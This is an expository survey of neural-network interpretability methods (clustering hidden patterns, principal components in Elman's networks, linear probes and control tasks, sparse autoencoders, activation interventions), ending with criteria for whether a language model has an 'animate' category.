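Researchers can also group a network's activations and check how well the groups alone reproduce its behavior. In 1998, Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks to predict the next word class, such as noun or article, in sentences from a school reader (*Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*). They sorted one network's hidden patterns into groups and charted only the moves from group to group. The chart predicted 43 percent of the next classes correctly with 6 groups and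 60 percent with 18, compared with 69 percent for the network itself.

The groups thus kept much of what the network had learned, but the researchers had chosen the number of groups. A table that looked up the last two word classes scored 62 percent without using any hidden patterns. A set of groups can therefore predict well even if the network does not use them.

### Why directions can mean more than units

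A tree also doesn't show how one hidden pattern leads to the next. Elman pointed this out in 1991, when he trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences such as *boys who Mary chases feed cats*. To predict *feed*, the network had to retain the information that *boys* was plural while it processed a clause with a different subject. It failed when Elman trained it on the full range of sentences from the beginning, but succeeded when he started with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps to 75 percent.

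Nobody can picture 70 dimensions, and looking at the units one at a time may not help. The table below gives invented activations for two hidden units.

| Noun | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural subject | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| plural object | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| singular subject | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| singular object | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

An activation of 0.5 on the first unit could mean a plural object or a singular subject. But the sum of the two activations depends only on number, and their difference depends only on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The sum and the difference each correspond to a direction in the hidden space. The next layer computes weighted sums, so it can use a direction as easily as a single unit. In NETtalk, one hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most units took part in several regularities.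 Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match units across networks.

Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden patterns for the training sentences to look for meaningful directions. He then tracked how the hidden pattern moved along the components, word by word, in individual sentences.

The second component marked the number of the main subject. Elman compared *boy who boys chase chases boy* with *boys who boys chase chase boy*, neither of which had occurred in training. Their paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical words *who boys chase*, and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affected what could follow.

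The first and eleventh components together showed how deeply a clause was embedded. A main clause such as *boy chases boy* traced a path across the plot. A relative clause traced a similar path shifted to one side, and the path for a clause inside that one was shifted again. The shifts became unreliable after about three levels.

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the patterns vary along them, which need not match how much they matter. In Elman's analysis, the eleventh component helped to show embedding, although the patterns varied more along ten others. Seventy components also allow 2,415 two-way plots, and someone who looks through enough of them will probably find a few that seem meaningful by chance. Elman's plots are more convincing than a chance finding because sentences with the same grammar followed the same kind of path. The method would fail altogether on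 the table above, because the four patterns vary equally in every direction and it would rank the sum and the difference no higher than any other perpendicular pair.

Elman's network also encoded some distinctions it didn't need for the task. In *boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy*, it could have treated the second relative clause as a repeat of the first without predicting any worse. But its hidden patterns differed between the two clauses, much as the hidden patterns in the larger network of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues differed for the same node depending on the route taken to it.

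### What a probe can read

A probe starts from a category that the researcher already has in mind. It is a small classifier that learns to read the category from a network's hidden patterns while the network's own weights stay fixed. Most probes compute a single weighted sum,

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

where **h** is the hidden pattern. A positive score means that the item belongs to the category.

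The simplest choice for **w** is the difference between the average pattern inside the category and the average outside it. In the first table of hidden activations, the average bird is (0.73, 0.80, 0.20) and the hammer is (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), so **w** is (0.63, 0.60, −0.70). If *b* puts the zero point halfway between these two patterns, the sparrow and the robin both score 0.80, the penguin 0.28 and the hammer −0.63. The probe labels all four correctly and also ranks the penguin as the least typical bird.

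However, the probe has only labeled the items used to build it. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) sets a better standard. If a direction represents grammaticality, a probe built from some kinds of grammatical error should also detect other kinds, and it should not respond to properties that merely correlate with grammaticality.

A linear probe can easily fit its training items because a weighted sum in *d* dimensions can divide *d* + 1 points in any way, barring exact coincidences such as three points falling on one line. Elman's 1990 network had 150 hidden units for 29 words, so a probe on the average patterns could split the words into two groups in any of about 537 million ways. It could separate words with an even number of letters from the rest as easily as it could separate nouns from verbs.

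*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this problem. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so *boy* might be labeled a verb throughout the text. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy on the real labels.

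Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored about 94 percent on real parts of speech and 74 percent on random ones, although it had appeared to be the most selective of the compared methods on another test. The paper questions the assumption that hidden patterns contain nothing that would help with random labels. These patterns usually identify the word, which is all the control task requires. A stricter test is to train the probe on some words and test it on others, because memorizing *boy* does not help with *girl*.

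The network may also contribute little to the information a probe finds. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that a probe can read the coordinates of places even from GloVe's fixed word vectors. A probe that reads geography or animacy from a large language model should therefore outperform the same probe on simple word vectors before we credit the network with that information.

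Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. Suppose the output layer gives the two units in the noun table equal weights, so its response depends only on their sum. A probe can still use the difference between them to tell subjects from objects perfectly, although changing that difference while keeping the sum fixed could never change an output.

Language models show the same gap. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed grammatical properties such as part of speech from BERT's internal activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy for a property did not reliably indicate whether the predictions depended on that property. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) likewise found that probes' accuracy at reading syntax from language models did not explain the models' performance on targeted syntax tests.

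### What sparse autoencoders add

A probe finds only categories that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, the tool that Heap and colleagues applied to transformers with random weights, need no such list. They rebuild a hidden pattern **h** as a sum of directions:

**ĥ** = Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ* **d***ᵢ* + **b**

Each **d***ᵢ* is a direction of length 1, and *fᵢ* is its activation, which cannot be negative. There are usually many more directions than hidden units. Training minimizes

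‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ*

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second penalizes any activation, so most of the *fᵢ* are zero for any one input. A "feature" is one of these directions together with the inputs that activate it.

The penalty on activation can hide a general category. Suppose that the pattern for *robin* is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one shared by all birds and one specific to robins. Rebuilding the pattern from a feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild it with an activation of √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Training may therefore produce a robin feature that includes the shared direction and a bird feature that does not activate for robins. Researchers call this feature absorption. Anyone who inspected the bird feature would conclude that the model does not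 treat robins as birds, even if its later layers use the shared direction for every bird.

Sparse autoencoders lost some of their reputation in 2025. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several on the same data from a Llama model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights, and found that only about 30 percent of the features were shared. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on sparse features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognizing harmful requests unlike those in their training data. The team made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

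The features can still be useful despite these results, but, like the readable features of random transformers, they need further testing. One way to test a feature is to remove it and see what changes. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with groups of features, including one that seemed to represent the first letter of a word. Without that group, the model still ranked single letters highly when asked about *break*, but many were letters from later in the word, such as *E*, *A* and *K*. The group therefore carried information specifically about first letters.

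*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used the same approach to test a probe that uses the activations of Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a statement is true. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Most of the features that best matched the probe's direction were not the ones the model used.

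### Changing the activations

An intervention changes a hidden pattern while the network is running and measures the effect on its output. If **u** is a category's direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher can add some amount α of it or remove it completely:

adding: **h** + α**u**

removing: **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**

Removal sets the pattern's value along that direction to zero. Setting the value to the average instead keeps the pattern closer to those the network normally produces. In the noun table, the average sum is 1.0. Setting every sum to 1.0 turns both kinds of subject into (0.7, 0.3) and both kinds of object into (0.3, 0.7). If the network uses this direction for number, it should no longer be able to choose between *chase* and *chases* but should still distinguish subjects from objects. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the term completeness for the requirement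 that the target property changes, and selectivity for the requirement that other properties do not.

Intervening on a direction is a stronger test than probing for it, because a probe can detect a direction that has no effect on the output. An intervention can also expose a mislabeled direction. For example, animate nouns are often subjects, so a probe for animacy may actually detect whether a noun is a subject. Changing the probe's direction would then alter how the network handles subjects, not how it handles animacy.

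A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network, so researchers also need to push equally hard in other directions for comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) did this for directions meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the right direction had an effect of 0.82, and none of four others exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right direction had an effect of 0.54, but three directions with other meaningful content had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction had an effect of 0.18, so a comparison with random directions alone would have made the Qwen effect look specific to the right direction.

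Removing a direction can be just as imprecise. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing one undid artificial damage to models' language, but also changed the undamaged models' answers in all 54 cases. The paper therefore did not conclude that the damage had worked through that direction.

An intervention that fails to change behavior is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training. The probes were nearly perfect from step 1,000, but adding their directions to the activations had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step. This preprint, by a single company researcher, tested only one simple kind of intervention. The probes may also have scored so well so early because they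 detected something obvious in the wording of the prompts.

### From kinds of animals to animacy

Researchers have only recently intervened on categories like those in this report. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, asked five models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models produced runs of related animals, such as sea animals, before switching to another kind. In four of the models, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a hidden pattern how strongly the model tends to say each word. The signal for a label such as *pet* rose before the model switched to pets and peaked at the switch.

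This rise alone is ambiguous, since the signal for *sea* could increase merely because the model is about to say *dolphin*. Leckie and colleagues therefore constructed directions from the signals for both animals and category labels. Adding these directions could make the model switch to a chosen category, which shows that they affect its behavior. But the category may not act as a unit, since a direction that separately favored dolphins, sharks and whales would have much the same effect.

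In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) intervened on connections instead of directions. They studied GPT-2 Small and three models with 3 or 4 billion weights, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They had each model continue pairs of phrases such as *The victim was examined by the* and *The victim was blinded by the*. The first phrase should continue with a person, and the second with an inanimate cause.

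For each phrase in a pair, the researchers took a model's average output for more than 400 nouns for people and subtracted its average for more than 400 inanimate nouns. A model succeeded if the result was positive for the first phrase and negative for the second, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. The models succeeded on 45 to 50 percent of 9,532 pairs. The researchers analyzed only those successes, so their results explain only how the models get such pairs right.

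The intervention copies the signals on selected connections from the model's run on one phrase into its run on the other. Suppose a model's preference for people is +2 after *examined* and −1 after *blinded*. If copying signals into the *blinded* run raises the preference to +1.55, the selected connections account for 2.55 points of the 3-point difference, or 85 percent. Punzo and colleagues call this share faithfulness. Qwen 3 reached 85 percent with 1.74 percent of its connections, while the other models needed 7 to 13 percent.

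Disabling only the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, meaning that less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two phrases remained. Disabling other sets of 20 connections did no comparable damage. After removing the important connections, the researchers searched for a backup that could do the same job and found no strong one.

The experiment also shows how principal components could have misled the researchers. The first two components of the models' earliest hidden patterns already clearly separated the two kinds of verb. Yet the first layer contributed little directly to the choice between people and things. It was still among the most important parts of the mechanism, passing information to later layers, which contributed most.

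The mechanism is less general than its name suggests. When Punzo and colleagues used different sentences and replaced the common nouns with names, the selected connections alone gave the right kind of answer only 5 to 52 percent of the time. The complete models did so 84 to 94 percent of the time, so they must have relied partly on other connections. Also, all the animate nouns in the main experiment were words for people.

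### Does a network have the category "animate"?

Before saying that a network has this category, a researcher would need to see the following:

1. A definition that covers difficult cases. It should say how to treat animals, plants, robots and storms as well as people, and the test should include them. Otherwise, a category of people could pass for a category of living things.
2. A probe that works on new words. It should do clearly better than it does on random labels, on an untrained copy of the network and on simple word vectors.
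3. Sensitivity to context. In a story about a rock that worries about its future, the pattern for *rock* should move toward those for animate nouns. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) found that language models' predictions adapt to unusual animacy almost as well as people do, but it did not test what happens inside them.
4. Effects in both directions. Moving *rock* toward the animate side should make *thinks* more likely to follow, and moving *woman* away from it should make *thinks* less likely.
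5. Little effect on anything else. The model should still write fluently and make verbs agree with their subjects, and equally large pushes in other meaningful directions should not have the same effect on animacy.
6. The same mechanism in several tasks. Whatever the researcher alters should affect the choice of pronouns and verbs as well as the endings of passive sentences.

The tree that grouped the hidden patterns of Elman's 1990 network had a branch for animate nouns, but Elman neither ran an untrained control nor altered the hidden patterns. A simple test would be to subtract the average pattern for inanimate nouns from the average for animate nouns, then add the difference to the pattern for *rock* at the start of a sentence. In training, only *move* and *break* could follow *rock* there. If the network uses this direction as a category, *eat* and *chase* should become more likely.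 Without such a result, we can say only that the network represents animate nouns with similar patterns.

The case for the four language models is stronger, because disabling a few connections destroyed the distinction and disabling others did not. But the evidence covers only people and inanimate causes in one kind of sentence, and the connections did not transfer reliably to other material. It supports the claim that these models have a mechanism for predicting a person after certain verbs. To call that mechanism "animate", researchers would have to show that it also responds to a dog or a bee, and that it helps the model choose between *who* and *which*.
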